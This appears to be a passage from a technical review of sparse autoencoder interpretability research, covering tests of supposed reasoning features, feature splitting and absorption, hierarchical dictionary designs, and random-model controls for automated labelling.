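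The ratio does not predict the results of the insertion test very well. A feature can spread its activity over many words and still be easy to activate with three of them. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, the candidates chosen on mathematics had the lowest average ratio, 0.40, yet 90% of them responded to inserted tokens. In layer 27 of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates chosen on General Inquiry had the highest average ratio, 0.71, but only 64% responded.

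### Counterexamples written by a model

Features that did not respond to inserted tokens might still respond to something other than reasoning, such as a formal style. Ma and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. They gave it each feature's most activating tokens and some reasoning texts with the activation on each token. Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might detect, then wrote false positives, which contained that pattern but no reasoning. It also wrote false negatives by paraphrasing the feature's strongest reasoning examples, with the paraphrases meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording.

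A false positive counted only if it activated the feature to at least half of its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a false negative only if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each kind had met these thresholds. It then classified the feature as genuine or not.

Ma and colleagues ran this search on 248 features from the main configurations, taking at most 20 from each. Gemini classified none as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. None of the 126 features from the further runs passed either.

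Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature in Gemma 3 4B is active on "I" in "First, I need to". According to Gemini, its activation was about 677 both on mathematical planning and on a text about wiping crumbs off a table. Another feature is active on vocabulary for breaking things down, including in software release notes, but it was inactive on a paraphrase that proposed to "split the big task into smaller bits". The false positives also had to be strong, so they are not the weak activations that Templeton and colleagues expected to mean little.

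Other counterexamples are less clear. In one false positive, a speaker assembling a bookshelf has to work out which board goes at the bottom and looks for pre-drilled holes near the edge. Another describes checking a car's tyres against the recommended pressure on the door label. A feature for planning ought to be active on ordinary practical problems like these. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One reads "Healthcare benefits significantly from machine learning integration", which states a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the texts and gave the verdicts, so a second judge would have been valuable.

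### Why sparse coding might keep the cue

The theoretical part of the paper gives a reason to expect these results. It treats the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as the sum of two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ stands for a cue that is the same in every case, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies between one wording of the reasoning and another. It is random, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. All k directions are at right angles, and the dictionary contains every one of them. The feature activations z then minimize

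‖h − Σᵢ zᵢ vᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where λ is again the strength of the L1 penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, each activation can be calculated separately. The penalty moves every value towards zero by λ/2, and any value smaller than λ/2 becomes exactly zero.

The cue is a single large value, so it loses only λ/2. The variation consists of many small values, each with a typical size of b/√(k − 1). The more directions it is spread over, the smaller these values are and the more of them fall below λ/2. On average, the share of the variation's squared length that survives is at most

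√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = (λ/b) · √(k − 1) / 2

The table gives the result for b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so values below 0.25 disappear. Its last column uses an exact expression from the proof.

| Directions for the variation | Typical value along each | Upper bound on the share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

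A cue with a = 1 has an activation of 0.75 in all three cases. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for Top-K dictionaries, where the largest possible share falls more slowly, roughly as K log k / k. The mechanism differs from feature absorption because no specific feature takes over cases from a general one.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the cue being the only stable part. If checking a result had its own direction, with the same strength in every wording, the penalty would treat it the same way as the cue, and a sparse dictionary would keep it. The theorem describes what happens if a model spreads reasoning over many directions, but it doesn't show that models do this. Ma and colleagues present it as a motivation for the experiments.

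The model also fixes the directions in advance, whereas training a real dictionary adjusts them. If certain wordings of the same move are common, a large dictionary could learn one direction for each wording, and each direction would capture much of the variation at once. Each of these features would fail the test of semantic invariance, although together they might cover the move quite well.

### Would other features pass?

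The result of zero out of 248 is hard to judge because Ma and colleagues did not run the same search on features for ordinary concepts, such as a landmark or a kind of coding mistake.

The insertion test would need changing for this purpose, because a recipe with "Golden Gate Bridge" inserted does mention the bridge and should activate the bridge feature. The search for counterexamples could be used almost unchanged, with Gemini describing the bridge without naming it and looking for other texts that activate the feature strongly. The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has passed an informal version of this test, but Templeton and colleagues tried only a few texts and did not search repeatedly for failures.

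A persistent search will find failures in almost any feature. Tian and colleagues found that the average feature is active on roughly 90% of new passages resembling its own examples. At that rate, 50 paraphrases would produce about five failures even if nobody tried to cause them, and the search has to find only three. Three false negatives are therefore weak evidence against a feature.

The speed of the search is more informative. About 75% of the 153 features for which the paper reports it needed no more than two rounds. A feature that failed on one paraphrase in ten would have only a 7% chance of producing three false negatives within two rounds. The candidates seem to depend on wording much more than such a feature would, but the comparison is not entirely fair because Gemini knew which tokens to avoid. Running the same search on 50 well-supported concept features would show how unusual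 these results are.

The s1K texts are mathematics and the Pile is mostly not, so the selection can also rank a feature for algebra or mathematical notation highly even if it has nothing to do with reasoning. Many of the published General Inquiry texts share stock phrases such as "To tackle this effectively" and "Initially, I need to", and many of the candidates respond to these. In Gemma 3, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features chosen in a given layer were the same for both reasoning sets, so most of the selection reflects something particular to one set of texts.

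Changing the ranking measure made little difference, but those runs used the same mathematics and Pile texts. A better test would compare chains of thought with finished solutions to the same problems. Longer texts would also help, because 64 tokens hardly leave room to make a mistake, discover it and correct it, which is the sequence a backtracking feature would have to detect.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about how features are selected than about what a dictionary contains. They show that a large d is not enough to justify the label "reasoning". Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion similarly, saying that their results do not rule out features that combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features or represented nonlinearly.

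### A steering test that lowered the scores

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three highest-ranked features from layer 22, at twice each feature's maximum activation.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes the changes as minimal, which does not fit the results for the first two features. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the steering often prevented the model from giving a valid answer.

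Steering the model strongly in almost any direction could lower its accuracy, and the experiment has no comparison with an unrelated direction of the same size. The fall in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the features are only vocabulary, or that the model normally reasons with them. Ma and colleagues give the test little weight, since even simple changes to the words a model writes can raise its scores on such benchmarks.

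### Two studies of one dictionary

For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, Ma and colleagues used the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues had trained and searched for features of uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Of the 100 candidate features in it, 77 responded to inserted tokens when the reasoning texts were mathematical, and 59 did when the texts came from General Inquiry. Gemini examined 40 remaining features, and none passed.

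The two studies may not have examined the same features, so this may not be a direct refutation. Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by Cohen's d. Galichin and colleagues used ReasonScore, which compares activity near ten chosen words with activity elsewhere in chains of thought, so their selection did not use the difference between mathematics and web text. Ma and colleagues don't report how many of the 46 features from that earlier search are among their own candidates.

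Both studies find features that are especially active in text that looks like reasoning. Steering such a feature can make a model write more checks even if the feature doesn't represent checking. Ma and colleagues explain how this might happen. A feature that detects "wait" may also make the model more likely to write "wait", and the model then reconsiders because reconsidering usually follows that word. If this is right, the steering results of Galichin and colleagues could still be entirely correct.

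The two groups disagree about what the features represent. Galichin and colleagues give them labels such as "reflection", which suggest that the model is re-evaluating a step whenever the feature is active. Ma and colleagues regard such a label as a hypothesis, and think that a feature's activity near certain words isn't enough to establish it. The two groups would have little left to disagree about if the label were "language of reflection" instead.

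A feature with such a label, such as one that governs when the model writes "wait", could still matter a great deal to how well the model reasons. When Galichin and colleagues stopped the model from writing their ten words, its accuracy on AIME fell by more than half. To find out whether the 46 features do more than govern when the model writes such words, one could measure their activity on corrections written without any of the ten words, and on the ten words in text where nobody corrects anything.

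### Dictionaries for sentences and steps

If single words are the problem, training the dictionary on larger pieces of text might help. Venhoff and colleagues did this with sentences, sorting them into 5 to 15 categories. They wanted the categories to be interpretable, to cover every kind of reasoning step and to overlap as little as possible. Categories could meet all three aims and still sort sentences by their typical opening words.

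Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a larger sentence-level dictionary in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*. They split a small DeepSeek-R1 model's answers to 500 mathematics problems into steps and took the activation vector at the delimiter token that marks each break. They then trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on these vectors without labels. Afterwards, GPT-5 classified each step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other.

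The directions of the features most active on reflection and on backtracking formed two fairly compact groups, which overlapped with each other more than with the rest. Separation was generally better in later layers. This shows that the dictionary captures something related to the categories. However, GPT-5 classified written steps, and steps of reflection tend to use similar words, so the grouping may reflect vocabulary.

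To test the effect on the model, Zhang and colleagues averaged the directions specific to reflection into a single vector w of length 1. They then removed its component from the activation vector at the end of every step:

h' = h − w (w · h)

Reducing the component made the model write fewer self-checking phrases and shorter answers, while increasing it had the opposite effect. In a published example, the final answer stayed the same in all cases. The effects were in the same direction on other tasks and in Qwen3-8B.

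However, these directions came from the last layer, as in the main experiments of Fang and colleagues, so a change at the end of a step can act directly only on the first token of the next step. The reflection vector may simply make an opening such as "Wait" more or less likely, and the rest of the step would follow from that opening. Ma and colleagues propose this same mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that training will recover the true directions of the behaviours, up to their order and scale, if every activation vector is a sum of a few such directions plus limited noise and each behaviour present has at least a certain strength. Ma and colleagues instead assume that everything except the cue is spread thinly over many directions. Both theorems can be correct because they rest on different assumptions about the model, not about sparse coding. Only experiments can show which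 assumption is closer to the truth.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, which reconstructs the words of a step instead of an activation vector. The encoder is a small language model that reads the earlier steps and the current one, and summarizes the current step in a sparse list of features. The decoder, another small language model, receives the earlier steps and the features, and has to reproduce the current step word for word. Since the decoder already has the earlier steps, the features need to carry only what is new. For example, if a step copies a number from an earlier one, the features need only indicate which number to copy.

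Yang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a step from its features. The table gives results on MATH-500 for versions built from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Perplexity measures how uncertain the prediction of the first token is, and a perfect score is 1.

| Features | Correctness (accuracy) | Logicality (accuracy) | Error in step length | Perplexity of first token |
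|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (statistical baseline) | 70.7% | 55.1% | 33.3 | 75.0 |
| Token-level dictionary, combined over the step | 86.9% | 67.4% | 30.3 | 18.6 |
| Step-level, Qwen | 82.7% | 76.6% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Step-level, Llama | 86.2% | 71.9% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The step-level features are better than the token-level ones at predicting whether a step is logical, but on this set they are no better at predicting whether it is correct. On the easier GSM8K problems they do predict correctness better, at up to 80.6% compared with 74.4%. Their largest advantages by far are in predicting length and first token, which are surface properties. One would expect this from a training objective that rewards reproducing the exact words.

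Yang and colleagues conclude that language models have some information about whether a step will be correct before they generate it. The experiment cannot show this, because the encoder's input already includes the step. For the same reason, the first token can be recovered from the input without being predicted. The encoder and decoder are also trained for this task, so their features need not correspond to directions in the model that wrote the reasoning.

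### Dictionaries for passages

Wang and colleagues compared dictionaries for single tokens with dictionaries for passages, or chunks, of 32 to 512 tokens. They trained all of them on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens of the Pile. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with about 128 active at a time. A Mean-Chunk dictionary reconstructs the average activation vector of a chunk. A Cross-Chunk dictionary predicts the average for the neighbouring chunk, which should favour information that the two share, such as their subject. A Joint-Chunk dictionary does both.

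The study sampled 1,000 features at random from each dictionary to estimate how common abstract features were. A language model checked ten strong examples of each feature and passed the feature if at least six shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them. In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8% passed, compared with 17.2% in BatchTopK, an ordinary token-level dictionary. Random sampling makes this better evidence than a selection of striking examples, although the result depends on one model's classifications.

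Wang and colleagues tested features for five kinds of reasoning: backtracking, planning, causal explanation, reasoning from an assumption and generalizing from examples. A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind. The researchers used 400 of them to find the best feature in each dictionary and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents exceeded it. A language model then rewrote each test passage twice, once to keep the reasoning but remove its usual words, and once to keep the topic and words of that kind but remove the reasoning.

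The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the passages that backtrack without the usual words, while the features from both token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%. This suggests that a single feature can recognize at least one reasoning pattern in new wording. Ma and colleagues looked for this kind of result and did not find it.

The overall results are more modest. Wang and colleagues average how often a feature detects reasoning without the words and how often it ignores the words without the reasoning. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would miss every case of the first kind and get every case of the second kind right. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59% and 64%. The two token-level dictionaries, BatchTopK and Temporal, scored 46.6% and 25.9%. Temporal's low score means that its features often responded to the words and missed the reasoning.

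The comparison also disadvantages the two token-level dictionaries. The texts with words but no reasoning contain words that had activated those dictionaries' features, but the test has no texts written around whatever activates the Mean-Chunk feature. A token-level feature also counted as active if it exceeded its threshold on a single token. When Wang and colleagues averaged the BatchTopK activations over chunks and reset the thresholds, the BatchTopK feature stayed inactive on 24 percentage points more of the misleading backtracking texts, but it detected 31 points fewer of the original backtracking passages.

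Mean-Chunk features would probably do well on the insertion test of Ma and colleagues because averaging dilutes the inserted text: three tokens make up less than 5% of the average over a 64-token text. The search for counterexamples would be more demanding. It would use Gemini to infer what the passages that most strongly activate a feature have in common, then write new passages meant to make the feature respond wrongly. Wang and colleagues did not run this search, so their 66% does not show that the features would pass it.

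Their passages are also ordinary prose rather than chains of thought. For example, somebody meets an obstacle and changes a plan. A feature that activates on such a story may represent backtracking only as a topic. To connect it with the model's own reasoning, researchers would have to measure its activity while the model abandons one approach to a problem and tries another.

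## General and specific features: when one concept contains another

Most abstract labels cover many narrower concepts, as deception covers fraud, perjury and forgery. A feature for deception in general would have to be active on all three, even if the same dictionary has a separate feature for fraud. Feature absorption can prevent this, because the general feature may be inactive on cases that the fraud feature covers.

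In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call the general concept the parent. For example, "city" is a parent of "Paris" because every mention of Paris is a mention of a city. This kind of hierarchy is separate from the order of the layers. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They count "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis" because it is a more specific aspect of tennis, although a racket is not a kind of tennis.

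### One feature becomes several

The San Francisco features of Claude 3 Sonnet are one case of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found an earlier case in their one-layer model. A small dictionary had a single feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. None of the three represents base64 in general, but together they cover much of it.

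Chanin and colleagues found a simpler case in Gemma 2 2B. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the model's first layer, one feature was active on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". To detect such splits automatically, they trained one classifier on the most useful feature, another on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. Adding the second feature raised the score considerably for "L" but hardly at all for "N".

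Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues do not consider them a serious problem, because the pieces are easy to find and combine, and for some purposes two features for "L" may be more useful than one.

### Why the general feature falls silent

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model represents "city" by a unit vector p and marks Paris by adding a perpendicular unit vector c. The activation vector is then p for an ordinary city and p + c for Paris. A dictionary could have one feature for each direction, or it could merge the two directions in its Paris feature, which would then point along (p + c)/√2.

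| Direction of the Paris feature | Activations for another city | Activations for Paris | L1 penalty for Paris, before λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | City 1 | City 1, Paris 1 | 2 |
| (p + c)/√2 | City 1 | City 0, Paris 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, so the penalty favours the merged direction. Training a Top-K dictionary similarly favours merging, since one active feature replaces two. Merging adds no reconstruction error because Paris is always a city, so the dictionary never has to represent c on its own. If a concept sometimes occurred without its parent, the merged direction would reconstruct those cases badly.

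The encoder can stop the city feature from firing on Paris. If the feature has encoder weights p − c, where p is the city direction and c is the direction specific to Paris, its score is 1 for an ordinary city and 0 for Paris. Its own direction is still p, so someone who inspected only the direction would find nothing wrong.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four artificial concepts, each with its own direction. One concept was present in 25% of the training vectors and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, a dictionary of four features recovered all of them perfectly. They then let the second concept occur only together with the first, still in 5% of the vectors. The first feature no longer activated when the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction became a combination of the two concepts' directions. The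 other two features were unaffected. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

### A word that starts with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few examples, followed by "dog has the first letter:", and studied the activation vector on "dog". For each letter, they compared a linear probe with the feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe.

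No dictionary matched the probes. Features from the sparsest dictionaries tended to be active on few words with the wrong letter but to miss many with the right one. Features from less sparse dictionaries tended to miss fewer words with the right letter but to be active on more with the wrong one.

One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. A feature for variants of "short" was active instead. It was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main feature was, but about five times as active as the main feature normally is. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature normally would.

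The researchers checked this by ablation, measuring the difference between the correct letter's score and the average score of the other letters. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect of any feature. After they took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. So the feature for one word supplied the general information the model needed to name the letter.

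To measure how often this happens, they counted words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features for the letter were silent. A word counted as a case of absorption if one other feature had a much larger effect on the answer than any other and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is

number of absorptions / number of words that the probe classifies correctly

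Absorption occurred in every dictionary the researchers tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and some that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, with no obvious pattern across layers. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the measure doesn't count cases where the main feature is only weakened or where several features share the absorbed information. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the last token of the prompt.

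### Gaps in the most general features

A feature can only lose cases to more specific features, so the broadest features have the most opportunities for absorption, and a larger dictionary creates more of them. This fits the finding of Tian and colleagues that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. For example, a deception feature might miss fraud because a fraud feature activates on those cases instead. The deception feature's top-activating examples would still all concern deception, and a reader could not tell from its label that fraud is an exception.

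Chanin and colleagues note that this makes single features unreliable for monitoring behaviour such as deception. It also complicates ablation. Removing the main S feature cannot change how the model spells "short", because that feature is inactive on that word. Similarly, removing a general deception feature could leave a fraudulent reply unchanged even if the model used a representation of deception to write it. A researcher would also have to find the specific features that carry the missing part of the direction and remove that part from them.

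It is less certain how often absorption affects abstract concepts, because the measurements concern spelling, where the relation has no exceptions ("short" always starts with S). Perjury is always a form of deception too, but the model may not represent it as deception every time the word appears, for example in a list of criminal offences. If the specific concept often occurs without the general direction, merging them makes the reconstruction less accurate, so absorption becomes less likely. The gaps in a general feature may therefore depend on how consistently the model connects the two concepts.

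### Is there a correct list of features?

Splitting and absorption raise the question of whether a model has a correct list of features that a good enough dictionary would find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its entries cannot be divided into smaller ones).

Moving features between GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes is one way to test whether a dictionary is complete. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary probably had the information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while a dictionary of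 768 had nothing similar. The smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 on other inputs to 3.29 on inputs where this feature was active, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Of the larger dictionary's features, 657, or 43%, had no close match in the smaller one.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second dictionary on the directions of a first one. The first had 49,152 features and the second had 2,304, about four of which were active for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to.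 It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

These parts resemble features that a small dictionary learns directly from the model. Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries consist partly of combinations of simpler features. Two concepts can be combined this way even when neither contains the other. If a model represents three colours and three shapes independently, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two must be active at once. A dictionary with nine combined features, such as "blue square", uses only one at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours it.

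The evidence against atomic features is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The parts explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may be in the other 45%. The multiple-choice test was also fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random features. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is more direct. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for each task. They studied two models, and none of their dictionaries were as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

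### How a model might represent one concept inside another

A composite direction need not be a mistake by the dictionary. The model itself may represent a specific concept as a general one plus a refinement. Park and colleagues found evidence for this in 2024, which Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, summarize with an example about dogs. One direction indicates whether something is a dog. A separate space with only a few dimensions distinguishes the breeds, each of which is a corner of a geometric shape in that space. The vector for a particular breed is then a sum:

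corgi = dog + (corgi, given that it is a dog)

This has the same structure as p + c for Paris. On this account, a corgi feature whose direction includes "dog" describes the model's vector for a corgi quite accurately. The error is that the dog feature does not activate, even though the vector contains its direction.

Park and colleagues studied the matrix that turns the model's last vector into token scores. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this approach works only for single-token concepts, so it cannot test whether "Babe Ruth" falls under "baseball player". The paper therefore proposes a method for studying such relations in the intermediate layers.

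The geometry may also have a simpler origin than Park and colleagues supposed. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words appear near one another. In the vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, the first principal components separate broad categories and later ones separate narrower categories within them. Language models show the same pattern. Neither this pattern nor absorption requires the general direction and its refinement to be exactly at right angles. If p and c had a cosine similarity of 0.2, the merged feature would need an activation of about 1.55, still less than the total of 2 for two separate features.

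Geometry also limits what splitting can achieve. In the set-based framework of Zhang and colleagues, a ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If the vectors for Paris are surrounded by those for other cities, no single feature can be active on all the Paris vectors and none of the others. Several features together might still pick out Paris, if the Paris vectors are the only ones on which all of those features are active.

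### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

*Matryoshka dictionaries.* The simplest remedy changes the training objective. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces dictionaries that contain smaller ones, like Russian dolls. The first m features have to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest, for several values of m. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes it, in slightly different notation, each reconstruction is

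x̂(m) = c₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, for i from 1 to m

where c₀ is a constant vector. Training reduces the errors of all these reconstructions together. The values of m can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch of training data.

The Paris example shows why this helps. Suppose the city feature is in the smallest dictionary and the Paris feature is only in the full one. If the city feature doesn't activate on Paris, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it does, the error is 1. Under the L1 loss used earlier, merging saves only 0.59λ, so keeping the city feature active is better unless λ is above about 1.7. This protection requires a nested dictionary that contains the city feature but not the Paris feature.

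*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka dictionaries tend to be the best or close to it on tests of whether a few features can identify a concept or remove it from the model. Their results also improve or stay the same as the dictionary grows, whereas absorption gets worse with size in ordinary dictionaries. But even with the nested structure, a second training run may not produce the same general features.

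*A dictionary inside each feature.* Muchane and colleagues build the geometry of Park and colleagues into the autoencoder itself. A top-level dictionary has features for general concepts, and each of these has its own small dictionary for more specific ones. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ [ zⱼ dⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼ x) ]

The sum covers the 32 most active general features. For each one, zⱼ dⱼ is its own contribution, Vⱼ reduces x to four or eight numbers, SAEⱼ activates at most one of 16 or 64 specific features, and Uⱼ converts the result back to the original space. A specific feature can be active only if its parent is. The loss also includes the reconstruction error from the general features alone, so that they have to be useful without the specific ones.

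The researchers trained this design on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. With 64 specific features per general one, it reconstructed the vectors about as well as a standard dictionary that needed four times as much computation. On the first-letter task, its absorption was lower than that of standard dictionaries and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

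Its features also depended a little less on the language of the text. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight most active features on the last token of 1,000 English texts and their translations. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 in the standard dictionary. The French and Spanish versions shared 5.1, compared with 4.4.

The published hierarchies are plausible, but the specific features are not always kinds of the general one. A general feature for marriage has specific features for engagement and divorce, and one for the Bay Area has a specific feature for Stanford. In another hierarchy, the general feature responds to words that sound like "pay", and the specific one to the token "Pey" in the name of the Smurfs' creator. The design ensures that a general feature is active whenever its specific features are, but not that it represents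 a more abstract concept.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, show that one feature can be active whenever another is without representing a more general concept. One feature they studied is mainly active on words for time, such as "today" and "morning". By the usual test, a feature for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as its child, because the time feature was weakly active on those words too. Another feature, which was active on about 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, would count as the parent of most other features in the dictionary.

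They therefore add a second condition, that the parent's direction should help to reconstruct the child's concept. For a possible pair, they train a linear probe on the child's activity to estimate the direction of its concept, d*, and calculate

score = min(d* · d(child), d* · d(parent))

The score is low if either direction is barely related to the concept. It correctly excluded the political feature but kept two children of the time feature that were active in similar contexts.

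Their own dictionary gives each feature either a parent in a more general tier or no parent, and a feature with a parent can be active only when its parent is. The first tier has to reconstruct the vector alone, the first two tiers have to reconstruct it together, and so on. During training, the algorithm moves features that are never active to parents that are very active or reconstruct poorly.

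Cao and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 24,000 features for GPT-2. A pair of features passed the test if both were among the five features whose directions were most similar to the probe's. Tree dictionaries had substantially more passing pairs than Matryoshka or Top-K dictionaries. They showed about as much splitting and absorption as Matryoshka dictionaries and less than Top-K, and they reconstructed the vectors better than both. Features with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. The comparison favours the tree somewhat, because the researchers designed its training to meet the condition they later used to judge it. The tree also had many features that were never active, and some of its pairs still failed the test.

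### Seven requirements and a test on images

Each of these designs reflected its own notion of a good hierarchy. In June 2026, Grandien and colleagues proposed a common set of requirements for a parent feature and its children.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature stands for something a person can understand |
| Hierarchical abstractness | The child is more specific than the parent |
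| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent are related in meaning |
| Activation implication | The parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as active as the child |
| Frequent refinement | An active parent often has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | The parent tends to be more active when its children are more active |

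The requirements do not have to hold for every input. A model may assign a higher probability to a picture showing an egg than to the picture being related to chickens, so the egg feature can reasonably be more active than the chicken feature.

They then tested six kinds of dictionary on activation vectors from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and from Gemma 4's processing of images. For most dictionaries, they built the hierarchy afterwards by linking features that were usually active together, and measured its quality on 500,000 other images. Because all the vectors came from images, the results are indirect evidence about language models, although the main trends were similar for all three sources.

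An ordinary Top-K dictionary contained reasonable hierarchies. About a third of its features belonged to one, and most children were more specific than their parents and similar to one another. But the hierarchies were shallow, with 80 features at the third level or below for CLIP. A Matryoshka variant that has to reconstruct the input at several levels of sparsity had 1,147 such features. One of its hierarchies divided birds into types, then chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, and also included angels under birds. Another grouped swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions as well as images.

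The version with nested dictionary sizes, described above, reduced absorption but mostly learned abstract features with no clear order between parents and children. The two-level design of Muchane and colleagues did worse on meaning. Its children were active together with their parents, as the design requires, but were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear interpretation. Muchane and colleagues had judged meaning from examples, and on text rather than images, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Grandien and colleagues did not test tree dictionaries.

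Absorption remained a problem in all the hierarchies, and it could also be partial. When the parent and child features were both active, the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger. Matryoshka training made the parent less likely to be completely inactive when the child was active, but it did not reduce this weakening.

The L1 penalty would encourage gradual absorption too. If the Paris direction absorbs only half of p, the city feature needs an activation of 0.5 and the Paris feature one of about 1.12. The total is 1.62, compared with 2 for separate features and 1.41 for complete absorption. This cannot fully explain the results on images, because a Top-K dictionary limits the number of active features, not their total activation. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse dictionary with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

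If gradual absorption is also common in language models, weak activation of a general feature would be ambiguous. A deception feature might activate weakly because the text has little to do with deception, or because the text is such a clear case of fraud that a more specific feature has absorbed most of the general feature's activation.

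## Testing whether a labelled feature is a concept the model uses

Absorption can cause a deception feature to fail to activate on some kinds of deception. The label could also mislead in a more basic way, if the model has no concept of deception or has one but doesn't use it. When a label fits the texts that activate a feature, researchers often infer that the model has learned the concept, and from this that the model uses it when it writes.

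Controls can test both steps. A control is a comparison case in which the conclusion is known to be false, or in which something simpler could produce the same result. For example, a model with random weights has learned nothing. If the labels for its features score as well as those for a trained model's features, a good score does not show that a model has learned a concept.

### Models that have learned nothing

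Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. One version was the model before training, and another had all its weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A third also had random weights but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens at the input. As a case that ought to fail, they also gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred.

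Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each dictionary, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores with random inputs stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found for a single layer. The test therefore seems to become less informative as models grow.

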